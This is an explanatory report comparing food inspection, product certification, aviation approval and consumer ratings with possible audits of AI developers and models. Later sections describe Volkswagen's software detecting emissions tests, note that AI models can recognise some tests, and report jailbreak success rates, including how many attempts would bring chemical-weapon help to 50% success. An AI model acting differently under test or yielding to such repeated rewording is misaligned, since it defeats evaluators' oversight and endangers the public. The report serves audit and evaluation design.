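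They also found that the model wrongly assumed foodborne illness and other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other was rising. When they corrected this and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the estimated effect of grades was about zero. Compared with the whole state, the corrected model still showed a smaller drop, but the drop was no longer statistically significant when they included campylobacter, the other leading cause of bacterial food poisoning.

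In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) agreed that the drop was not significant when they compared Los Angeles with its neighbors, but still found it in comparisons with central and northern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant ones. Spillovers also cannot explain why salmonella in Orange County began falling before Los Angeles had any grades. A more likely cause is the salmonella testing, vaccination and HACCP plans that egg producers adopted in response to the outbreak.

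The grades may still have prevented some illness. The margin of error around the zero estimate includes a fall of up to about 18%, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the better designs could miss a substantial effect.

They did not re-examine the other two results. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a later study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, supports the finding that customers respond. It found that posting hygiene scores online cut customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%. The rise in scores is now harder to interpret, because the fall in illness was the main evidence that the higher scores came from cleaner kitchens.

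### How inspectors respond to grades

*Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) found strong signs of generous marking in San Diego, which has graded restaurants since 1947. An A requires 90 points out of 100. In the latest round of inspections, 703 restaurants scored exactly 90 and only two scored 89. Of 8,941 graded restaurants, eight had a B and none had a C. Some restaurants may have aimed for 90, and those that missed could pay for another inspection, but such a sharp break suggests that inspectors were also avoiding scores just below 90. The scale itself was also lenient. A kitchen lost four points for failing to heat poultry to 165°F, so it would still get an A if it had no other fault.

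The scores behind San Diego's letter grades helped predict later scores. A restaurant that scored 95 or more had an 80% chance of doing so again at its next inspection, compared with 47% for one that had scored lower, but customers saw an A in both windows. New York's grades varied, but a good score did not meaningfully predict how clean the restaurant would be later. Its system also took inspectors away from more serious hazards to settle disputes over grades.

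Los Angeles County tried to stop its scores from bunching at 90. For some violations, inspectors can deduct either two or four points, depending on how serious they judge the violation to be. In 2017 the county added a three-point penalty for restaurants with more than one four-point violation. Makofske (2025), in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?*, estimates that where the new penalty could change a restaurant's letter grade, it made inspectors 46% more likely to choose the smaller deduction. The inspectors who did this most seemed stricter than their colleagues in other respects, so the county could not solve the problem just by replacing its most lenient staff.

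Inspectors' results also depend on their schedules. Maria Ibáñez and Michael Toffel studied 12,017 inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey. In an early version of the work, *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (2017), they found that inspectors recorded about 3% fewer violations at each successive stop of the day, and 5% fewer when a visit might run past their usual finishing time. Inspectors also recorded more violations after visiting a place that had done badly. The average inspection found only 2.4 violations, so by the fourth visit of the day fatigue would reduce the count by about a fifth of one violation.

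The published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, estimates that inspectors would find 11% more violations if managers removed the effects of the daily schedule and doubled the extra vigilance that follows a bad inspection. Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors’ schedules could end many violations* (2018) reports the pair's estimate that such changes could prevent 19 million illnesses a year. That would be about 40% of all foodborne illness in the country, which seems far too much to expect from a modest increase in recorded violations. Their advice to limit the number of visits per day and to see school cafeterias and care homes first doesn't depend on this figure.

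### Top marks before two outbreaks

Peanut Corporation of America supplied peanut paste to cracker and cookie makers. One of them, Kellogg, required an audit of the supplier's plant in Blakely, Georgia. The supplier paid for the audit, and the auditor rated the plant "superior" in both 2007 and 2008, according to Quality Assurance Magazine's *Kellogg Scrutinizes Food Suppliers Due to Peanut Recall*. Salmonella in the supplier's products then infected at least 714 people and may have contributed to nine deaths.

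Moss and Martin reported in the *New York Times* in 2009 that the peanut company had known when the auditor was coming, and that he had less than a day to check the whole plant. He was an expert in fresh produce who did not know that peanuts could easily carry salmonella, and his instructions did not require him to test for it. Kellogg did expect auditors to review the plant's own test results, a spokeswoman told Perishable Pundit, a food trade site. But Food Engineering's *There's plenty of blame to go around* quotes the chairman of a congressional hearing as saying that the peanut company had covered up positive tests.

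In Food Engineering's *AIB claims mass media left out important information* (2009), the president of the audit firm AIB International protested that it was not the only auditor to pass the plant in 2008. That is a poor defense of private audits, since it means a second one missed the problem too. CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009) reports that Nestlé sent its own auditors to the producer's plants in 2002 and 2006 and refused to buy from it. Those auditors worked for the buyer, while AIB's customer was the firm it was auditing, a conflict of interest that also arises in AI testing.

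On July 25, 2011, an auditor spent about four hours in the packing shed of Jensen Farms, a Colorado melon grower. He noticed the danger but gave the shed 96%, a "superior" rating. Within weeks, people who had eaten the farm's cantaloupes were falling ill with listeria. The CDC's final count, *Multistate Outbreak of Listeriosis Linked to Whole Cantaloupes from Jensen Farms, Colorado* (2012), lists 147 infections and 33 deaths.

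The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012) explains how the farm scored so well. The auditor wrote on the front page that the water for washing the melons contained no disinfectant, which the FDA later called a probable cause of the contamination. He deducted no points because Primus Labs, the company in charge of the audit, penalized only violations of regulations, and the FDA recommended disinfectant only in guidance. The head of Primus's subcontractor told the committee's staff that "guidelines are opinions" while "regulations are law".

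The year before, the farm had used chlorine in a cooler that recirculated its water. The owners said they replaced the cooler because the previous auditor had suggested it. The replacement was second-hand potato equipment that was hard to clean. The FDA later found listeria in 13 of 39 samples from the site. Audits did not normally include such sampling at the time, but buyers began to demand it after the outbreak.

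A pass also gave buyers very little information, because 98.7% of Primus Labs' audits in 2010 resulted in a pass. The farm's distributor could not remember a buyer ever asking a grower that had passed to fix something.

### What AI oversight could borrow

An AI developer, like a food plant, keeps changing what it makes and how. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its safety decisions and the models that only its staff use. They propose thorough periodic reviews, extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring in between.

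AI developers could organize their safety checks as food producers do under Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). A developer would identify the steps where it can still prevent harm, such as choosing the training data, first letting a model act on the company's internal systems, releasing it to customers, and changing its filters. At each step, it would set a limit, check whether the limit is met, give someone the authority to stop the process, and keep records for an outside inspector. This would cover dangers that arise before release, when a test of the finished product would come too late to prevent them.

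Several checkpoints also help when one fails, but only if they are independent. Cooking, for example, can kill bacteria that a meat inspector could not see. Jensen Farms had visits from its auditor, its distributor and retailers' quality staff, and the owners took the lack of complaints as a sign that all was well, but the distributor's representative had looked mainly at the paperwork. An AI developer's customers, insurers and regulators could make the same mistake if they all relied on one audit.

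The auditor also needs to be free to count a danger that is not on the list. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should be able to set their own measures and criteria instead of only confirming the company's choices, and warn that audits could become a "checkbox exercise".

The science behind food safety limits is harder to copy. In 1922 the bacteriologists Esty and Meyer published measurements of how long heat takes to kill the spores that cause botulism. Canners still use a standard based on that work, about three minutes at 250°F, which cuts the number of spores by a factor of a trillion. Food inspectors also know where to concentrate, since salmonella and campylobacter account for about 80% of US hospital admissions for bacterial food poisoning. AI has no comparable limits. A developer can test how often its model refuses dangerous requests, but nobody knows what refusal rate would make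 the model safe enough to release. An inspector could therefore confirm that the developer had followed its safety plan without knowing whether the plan was good enough.

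## Product certification: standards, laboratories and marks

Electrical goods have measured limits, and laboratories have checked products against them for more than a century. Private organizations do most of this testing, and governments decide which products require it.

### How a hair dryer earns its mark

A hair dryer that falls into someone's bath can electrocute them even if it is switched off, because some of its parts stay live while it is plugged in. Hair dryers sold in the United States therefore have a bulky plug that cuts the power when the dryer gets wet.

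The plug comes from UL 859, a written standard for hair dryers and similar products published by UL Standards & Engagement, a nonprofit *standards body*. Committees of manufacturers, safety officials, testing firms and consumer representatives vote on its contents. The standard has required protection in water since 1987 for dryers that are switched off, and since 1991 for dryers that are running.

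A laboratory then tests samples of a new dryer. Technicians drop one into water and check that the plug cuts the power fast enough to prevent a fatal shock. They also block the air intake to see whether the dryer catches fire, and they pull on the cord.

If the samples pass, a certifier (often the same company as the laboratory) writes a file describing the design in detail, including important components. The manufacturer may then put the certifier's mark on every dryer that matches the file. An accreditor checks the laboratory and the certifier.

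The certifier's inspectors visit the factory unannounced, typically four times a year, and compare dryers from the production line with the approved design on file. The government acted last, in 2011, when the US Consumer Product Safety Commission declared hair dryers without the protective plug a "substantial product hazard", which makes it easier to recall them or stop them at the border. The commission recorded more than a dozen electrocutions a year from hair dryers in water in the early 1980s, and very few since the plugs became standard.

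The committees changed the standard only after people had died. Standards usually develop this way, because a laboratory can test only for dangers that somebody has noticed and learned to measure.

### The fire insurers' laboratory

No federal law requires home hair dryers to be certified, although large retailers generally insist on it. Fire insurers were the first to push for certification. In 1893 they sent William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, to examine the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. He persuaded them to pay for a permanent laboratory, which opened the next year and became Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1901.

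Insurers paid for fires caused by bad wiring, so they would lose money if their laboratory, UL, passed a dangerous lamp. The auditor who passed the peanut plant in Georgia had no such stake. Manufacturers' fees later replaced the insurers' money, which created the usual problem of a certifier depending on its customers. UL's testing business, UL Solutions, has been publicly traded since 2024.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) generally requires American employers to use electrical equipment that a private "nationally recognized testing laboratory" has certified. The rule covers a hair dryer in a salon but not one at home. OSHA's rules once named only two laboratories, UL and Factory Mutual. A competitor, MET Laboratories, challenged this in court, and since 1988 any laboratory has been able to apply for recognition. OSHA leaves equipment testing to the laboratories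 and checks each applicant's competence and its independence from manufacturers and employers.

### What the CE mark means

In the European Union, the same hair dryer usually goes on sale on the basis of the manufacturer's own declaration, and nobody outside the company has to examine it first. EU law sets broad requirements, for instance that an appliance must not give people electric shocks, and European standards bodies write the technical details. A manufacturer that follows the relevant standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover unless shown otherwise, which is called a "presumption of conformity". The manufacturer tests the dryer or pays a laboratory to do so, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration and attaches the letters CE. It must keep the file for ten years in case a market inspector asks for it.

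Riskier products, such as gas boilers and most medical devices above the lowest risk class, need a *notified body*, a certifier that a national government has assessed and reported to the European Commission. The CE mark on a pacemaker therefore means much more than the one on a hair dryer, but the only visible difference is the notified body's four-digit number. The EU's AI Act applies the same system to high-risk uses of AI.

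### Two ways to approve a car

In the United States, car makers certify their own cars. Under a 1966 law, the manufacturer states on a label in the door frame that the car meets federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys and tests some cars, and it can order a recall. In Europe, a car maker needs *type approval* from a national authority, which must pass the design before the first car is sold. The authority or a laboratory working for it tests representative cars. Approval in one EU country is valid in all of them, and the authority continues to check that the factory builds the approved design.

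The difference matters most for features that no standard covers. In 2015 Tesla introduced Autopilot, which steers and brakes under the driver's supervision, without asking NHTSA, because no federal standard dealt with such systems. In December 2023, after an investigation of more than two years, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers paying attention. European rules limited automatic steering from the start, so European drivers got fewer features and got them later. The American rate of road deaths per person is more than twice the EU's, but this doesn't show which approach is better, because Americans also drive more, in heavier vehicles and on different roads.

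Type approval has its own weakness, because manufacturers know what the test looks like. Volkswagen wrote software that recognized an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. On the road, its diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Both the German authority and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved the cars, since American law requires approval for emissions, though not for crash safety. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Since 2020, the European Commission has been able to test cars already on sale and fine the manufacturer up to €30,000 for each one that breaks the rules.

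### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation has the most demanding target. A critical function such as flight control must fail no more than once in a billion hours. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) presents aviation as a model for AI because aviation sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

Regulators derived the limit of one failure in a billion flight hours from the accident record. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible system failures that could each destroy it. To keep the total at one per ten million hours, each failure could happen only once in a billion hours.

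Nobody can confirm that rate by flying the aircraft. To be 95% confident that a component fails no more than once in a billion hours, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure, because a component with a higher failure rate would have at most a 5% (e⁻³) chance of producing that result. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to accumulate those hours.

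Engineers therefore calculate the system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose a flight computer fails once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft has two. If the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours. If the computers share a sensor, a single fault can give both of them wrong data, and the calculation is invalid.

The calculation does not work for software either. Software doesn't wear out, and every copy contains the same mistakes, so two copies will go wrong together. The industry's software standard, DO-178, therefore covers how engineers write and check the code, with stricter rules where a fault would have worse consequences. For the most critical software, engineers must link every requirement to the code that carries it out and to a test of that code. When a decision in the code depends on several conditions, the tests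 must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

According to Levy and Perl, no commercial aircraft has crashed because software certified under this standard failed. This impressive record covers only failures to do what the software's designers specified, so it excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which the software did what Boeing had specified.

### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 as an update of a design the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first approved in 1967. Its new engines were larger and sat further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. Late in development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far as before. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

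Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that if MCAS activated by mistake, the pilots would recognize the problem and correct it within seconds. It therefore classed a false activation in normal flight as "major" instead of "catastrophic". Major failures are allowed to happen as often as once in 100,000 flight hours, so the one-in-a-billion target for catastrophic failures did not apply and a single sensor seemed good enough.

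In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with the FAA's agreement. In March 2019, another faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and the crash killed 157 people.

Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. The FAA has too few engineers to check a whole airliner, so it authorizes some of a manufacturer's staff to check compliance on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 investigation found that important FAA staff did not know how powerful MCAS, the plane's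 flight-control software, had become. It also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees who acted for the FAA said they perceived undue pressure.

A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was basically sound but needed improvement. FAA engineers might also have accepted the assumption about pilots, which was common in the industry. But Boeing's employees had a reason not to question it, and the FAA would have had a chance to do so if it had known about the changes to MCAS.

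The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. MCAS now compares readings from both sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too far, and cannot overpower the pilots. A law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that move the controls without a pilot's command. It also requires the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and lets the agency fine companies that interfere with their work.

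The FAA also took over the final check of each new MAX from Boeing. That did not prevent an accident in January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because factory workers had not replaced four bolts. The design was sound, but Boeing had not built the aircraft to match it. The FAA then limited MAX production to 38 a month and raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. By then it had also let Boeing resume some of the final checks, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks.

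### The wrong gel

The German certifier TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for silicone breast implants from Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company. It approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and the implant's design in 2004. The design specified a medical gel from an American supplier, NuSil, but from late 2002 PIP had been filling many implants with a different, undeclared gel. French health inspectors discovered this in March 2010. The gel could cause inflammation and the implants could rupture early, so health authorities in France and elsewhere advised women to have them removed. According to government estimates reported by Claims Journal (2013), more than 42,000 women in Britain and 30,000 in France had received PIP implants.

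PIP's accounts showed that it bought no NuSil gel in 2004, yet it made about 20,000 implants that year. The company had deleted its purchases of the unauthorized gel from its computer records but had not entered false purchases of NuSil gel in their place. TÜV's auditors examined the purchasing department that November and did not act on the mismatch. They announced their visits in advance, which gave PIP's workers time to hide the unauthorized gel. These facts come from a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), which drew on the criminal investigation.

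The legal dispute was about how thoroughly a certifier must check. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records, but that it must do whatever is needed to find out if there are signs that a device breaks the rules. TÜV maintains in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test implants. It told the French court that matching gel to implants required sorting through orders for many raw materials, which made sense only if it already had grounds for suspicion. The judges replied that TÜV's own auditors had described checking supplies as one of the first steps of an audit. A year without any purchases of the approved gel was itself a sign that something was wrong.

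TÜV had a fair case in other respects. The criminal courts found that PIP had defrauded TÜV as well as the patients. TÜV also argued that up to 2007 PIP's implants had ruptured no more often than other makers', so injury reports would not have revealed the fraud.

Courts in different countries reached opposite conclusions about the same audits. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) counts more than 240 German decisions in the company's favor, the last of them that year, and says that Belgian, Italian and Spanish courts also rejected claims. In France, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence accepted claims from 13,456 women but rejected those of another 6,205 because they could not prove they had the certified model, according to its press release *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that each successful claimant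 was to receive €3,000. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that the same court later awarded 13 women more, an average of €16,555 each.

In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV had been negligent. But it overturned the damages in the case before it, because the appeal court had held TÜV responsible from April 2001, more than a year before the fraud began. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that it sent the question to the appeal court in Lyon, along with the claims of more than 200 women in Sweden that another court had rejected. In 2024 the Cour de cassation again held that the certifier could be liable for not making inspections that might have exposed the defect, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026).

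The women pursued TÜV partly because PIP had gone into liquidation two weeks after the inspection. PIP was the kind of firm Shavell describes, one that cannot pay for the harm it causes. A certifier with money can compensate victims instead, though slowly. The prospect of paying damages should also make certifiers inspect more carefully, but only where courts are willing to award them.

The case heavily influenced new EU rules on medical devices, according to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017). Notified bodies must now make a surprise visit to each manufacturer of higher-risk devices at least once every five years and test samples. In 2023 the French medical journal *Prescrire* still expected the stronger powers to take several years to have an effect.

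### The gasoline-powered alarm clock

Energy Star is a US government label for products that use less energy than most. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, tested how easily the label could be obtained by fraud. It invented four companies, with websites and rented mailboxes, and submitted 20 products that did not exist.

GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that 15 of the 20 fake products investigators submitted received the label. The program rejected two and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended. One approved product was a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. A computer monitor won approval within 30 minutes. The program also approved a heat pump with better claimed figures than any product already on its list, without asking how it achieved them. Two of the fake companies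 received inquiries from real firms that wanted to buy their products.

For most products, the Energy Star label was a self-declaration, although it looked like a government certificate. Energy Star required independent verification for only 4 of GAO's 20 applications. The verification worked in the two cases where Energy Star chose the firm that did it. In another case, GAO got around the requirement simply by stating that the product met an ozone safety standard.

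GAO did not examine the checks on products already in shops, which officials said would catch cheats. Those checks relied largely on manufacturers testing their competitors' products and reporting violations. This can work for products that have competitors, such as refrigerators, but no manufacturer was likely to buy and test a gasoline-powered alarm clock. From 2011 the EPA required independent certification of every labeled product, based on tests in recognized laboratories, and had certifiers retest a share of them each year.

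### What certification takes for granted

Certification needs a standard that clearly defines what to measure and stays the same long enough for laboratories to use it. This can be difficult even for refrigerators. GAO describes how an agreement between LG Electronics and the Department of Energy on how to test some LG refrigerators led to a lawsuit over whether each side was keeping to it. Standards committees often take years to agree, and AI developers may release several generations of models in that time.

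The sample also has to represent what people will use. One hair dryer from a production line is much like the next, and bathwater behaves the same way in every home. When an AI model is tested, the sample includes the requests that testers type, and small differences between requests can change the result. Levy and Perl cite experiments in which minor changes in the format of a harmful request made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time.

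Levy and Perl want to apply aviation's approach to AI in two steps. An authority would first set the highest acceptable failure rate and the conditions in which it applies. Testers would then estimate an upper limit on the system's actual rate from random samples. They demonstrate the method on an automatic braking system, where the failures that matter are easy to define. But the method treats failures as accidents and does not cover deliberate attacks, such as rewording a request for help with a weapon until the model complies.

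Finally, the design must not change after the test. PIP changed the gel, and Boeing changed MCAS after parts of the FAA had formed their view of it. A manufacturer that wants to replace a component in a certified hair dryer must tell the certifier, which may retest it. This is practical for products that change every few years.

Cars now change more often because manufacturers update their software over the internet, so European type approval also checks how manufacturers handle updates. Since July 2024, the maker of any new car sold in the EU has needed a certificate for its update process, and it must go back to the authority before releasing an update that affects anything the approval covers. Brundage and colleagues propose a stricter rule for AI in which each audit finding would list the conditions under which it holds and would lapse automatically when one of them changed.

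## Consumer ratings and public disclosure

Ratings help buyers choose between certified products, which all carry the same mark. The organization that publishes the ratings doesn't need the power to keep products off the market, but ratings work only if buyers believe them and act on them.

### Buying without telling the maker

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit founded in 1936, buys the products it tests from ordinary shops, and its buyers don't say whom they work for. This prevents manufacturers from sending specially prepared samples. The organization accepts no advertising, so it can criticize a company's product without losing advertising income from that company.

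An independent tester can still run a bad test. In January 2007 Consumer Reports announced that most of the infant car seats it had tested failed in crashes at 35 to 38 miles per hour. Government engineers then found that its laboratory had simulated side crashes at more than 70 miles per hour, and it withdrew the report within two weeks. Simonsohn (2011), in *Lessons from an "Oops" at Consumer Reports*, studied online auctions of the seats and found that buyers followed the ratings at first and stopped once Consumer Reports withdrew them.

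The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and Euro NCAP crash-test cars and publish the results. American car insurers fund IIHS, and they have the same stake in accurate results as the fire insurers who first paid for UL. IIHS rates cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor. European governments, motoring clubs and insurers support Euro NCAP, which gives cars up to five stars. Manufacturers can pay Euro NCAP to test a model, but Euro NCAP staff choose the individual car.

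In Euro NCAP's first results, in 1997, the Rover 100 earned one star out of four. The car was legal to sell, but its sales collapsed and Rover soon stopped making it. Some manufacturers complained that no car could earn four stars, but the Volvo S40 did so five months later.

Car buyers care less about the safety of people outside the car than of those inside it. Euro NCAP at first scored pedestrian protection separately, and the Citroën C6 was the first car to earn the maximum, in 2005. In 2009 Euro NCAP made pedestrian protection part of the overall rating, so a manufacturer that wanted five stars had to protect pedestrians too. Ratings of AI models have the same problem with dangers such as help with weapons, which mostly threaten people other than the developer's customers.

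### Do the stars predict who survives?

Careful drivers may prefer cars with high ratings, so a low death rate in those cars could be due to the drivers. Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, avoided this problem by studying Swedish crashes between two cars. Both drivers were in the same collision, so the comparison does not depend on who was more likely to crash. Cars with three or four stars had about a 30% lower risk of serious or fatal injury than cars with two stars or no rating. The risk of minor injury was about the same.

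Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall (2010) later found a 68% lower risk of death in five-star cars than in two-star cars. The margin of error was 32 percentage points, because few of the crashes were fatal.

American data support the same conclusion. Teoh and Lund (2011) found that when another vehicle hit the driver's side, drivers of cars that IIHS rated good for side crashes were 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars it rated poor. They adjusted for driver and vehicle differences, though such adjustments are never complete.

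### Stronger on the driver's side

In 2012 IIHS introduced a harder test, in which the outer quarter of a car's front on the driver's side hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. The barrier misses the main beams meant to absorb the impact. Of the first 11 cars tested, all luxury models, only three rated good or acceptable. Over the next four years, 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating.

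In 2016 IIHS ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had rated good on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have rated good again. Three would have rated acceptable and two marginal. The Toyota RAV4 would have rated poor, because the barrier pushed its structure in 13 inches further than on the driver's side and a door opened.

Two of the seven vehicles, including the RAV4, were visibly built differently on each side. The other five looked symmetrical, but most also protected the passenger less well than the driver. IIHS began rating the passenger side in 2017, and 10 of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating.

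The manufacturers had broken no rule, and they did make drivers safer. The driver's side was a sensible place to start because every car on the road has a driver, while the passenger seat is often empty. But buyers had no way to know that the rating applied to only one side.

### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen's diesel cars had low emissions only in the laboratory. Contag and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, found that the engine software recognized an emissions test by checking the steering wheel and by comparing how far the car had travelled with how long it had been running. Official tests follow a published pattern of speeds, so a car whose distance over time matched that pattern was almost certainly in a laboratory.

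The cheating made the cars more attractive to buyers. When Consumer Reports later kept a 2011 Jetta in its test mode on the road, the car's highway fuel economy fell from 50 to 46 miles per gallon. *Green Car Journal* had named the diesel Jetta its Green Car of the Year for 2009, but Volkswagen lost the award after the scandal.

The West Virginia researchers who exposed the problem had tested two Volkswagens on the road. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. In December 2014 Volkswagen recalled about 500,000 American cars for a software update that it said would fix the problem. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found their emissions were still too high. Volkswagen confessed in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its 2016 diesels.

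Outside testers could show that something was wrong, but regulators got an explanation only because they could block future products. By then, the extra pollution from the cars in the United States had caused about 59 early deaths, according to Barrett and colleagues (2015). Like the software in those cars, AI models can recognize some tests, although nobody programs them to.

### Grading AI companies

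The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities since 2023, scores AI companies on how much they disclose rather than on safety. A company can earn one point for each of 100 items, such as the sources of its training data, the computing power it used and the way it tested for risks. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They relied on the companies' own reports where they could, and gathered public information themselves for six companies.

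The average score in 2025 was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024, partly because the researchers made some items harder and added four companies that scored poorly. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's website for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

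The large developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one. The three most open companies sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy. Most people who use a chatbot never ask where its training data came from, so disclosure does not influence their choice of model the way star ratings influence car buyers.

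The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on safety itself. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026, from company documents, news reports, published test results and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. The table shows the overall results and two of the areas. "Existential safety" means readiness to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

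| Company | Overall grade | Score (A = 4.0) | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

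These grades are expert opinions, so they are harder to check than crash-test results. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. It also acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are true.

Two of the indicators partly measure a company's attitude toward the institute. One is whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire, and the other is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, organized by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. These indicators can't account for much of the gap between first and last place, because they are two of ten in an area that counts for a sixth of the total.

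The index has been published since 2024, but low grades have not stopped companies from retreating from their safety commitments. The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that voluntary safety measures have begun to erode before governments have established a lasting alternative.

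### Grading AI models

Other ratings test the models directly. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, sends a chatbot thousands of requests in 12 categories of harm, including violent crime, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. Specially trained AI models judge whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules. MLCommons says it has 12,000 public practice requests in each language and another 12,000 secret ones for the official test.

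MLCommons sets every grade except the top one relative to a reference system, which combines the two small open-weight models that do best. A chatbot is "good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many bad answers as the reference. The top grade, "excellent", has a fixed limit of fewer than one bad answer in 1,000.

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists grades for 15 systems from 2024. None was excellent, four were very good, eight good, two fair and one poor. Two Mistral models were rated fair on their own and good with a filter on their answers, so the grade depended on the rest of the product as well as the model.

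The test uses single requests written by researchers, without *jailbreaks*, the tricks people use to get around a model's refusals. MLCommons later tried jailbreaks on 39 models, and none did as well as it had on the ordinary test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several frontier models were rated good or very good in normal use and that every model tested did worse under attack.

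A newer rating includes some of these attacks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduces a safety index that combines five tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. A model that refused everything would be safe but useless, so the score also counts how often the model answers harmless requests on the same subjects, though it gives more weight to refusals of harmful requests.

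Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and tests open-weight models without adding safety filters, because a malicious user could run them that way. This is realistic, but it means the index compares some finished products with some models on their own. The index leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer is often disputed. Industry partners helped decide which harms mattered most, and the two main partners, NVIDIA and Microsoft, also make AI models.

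Gray Swan, a company that specializes in attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, reports results for 78 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In November 2026, individual attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 50% after about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 12 on Gemini 4 Neon.

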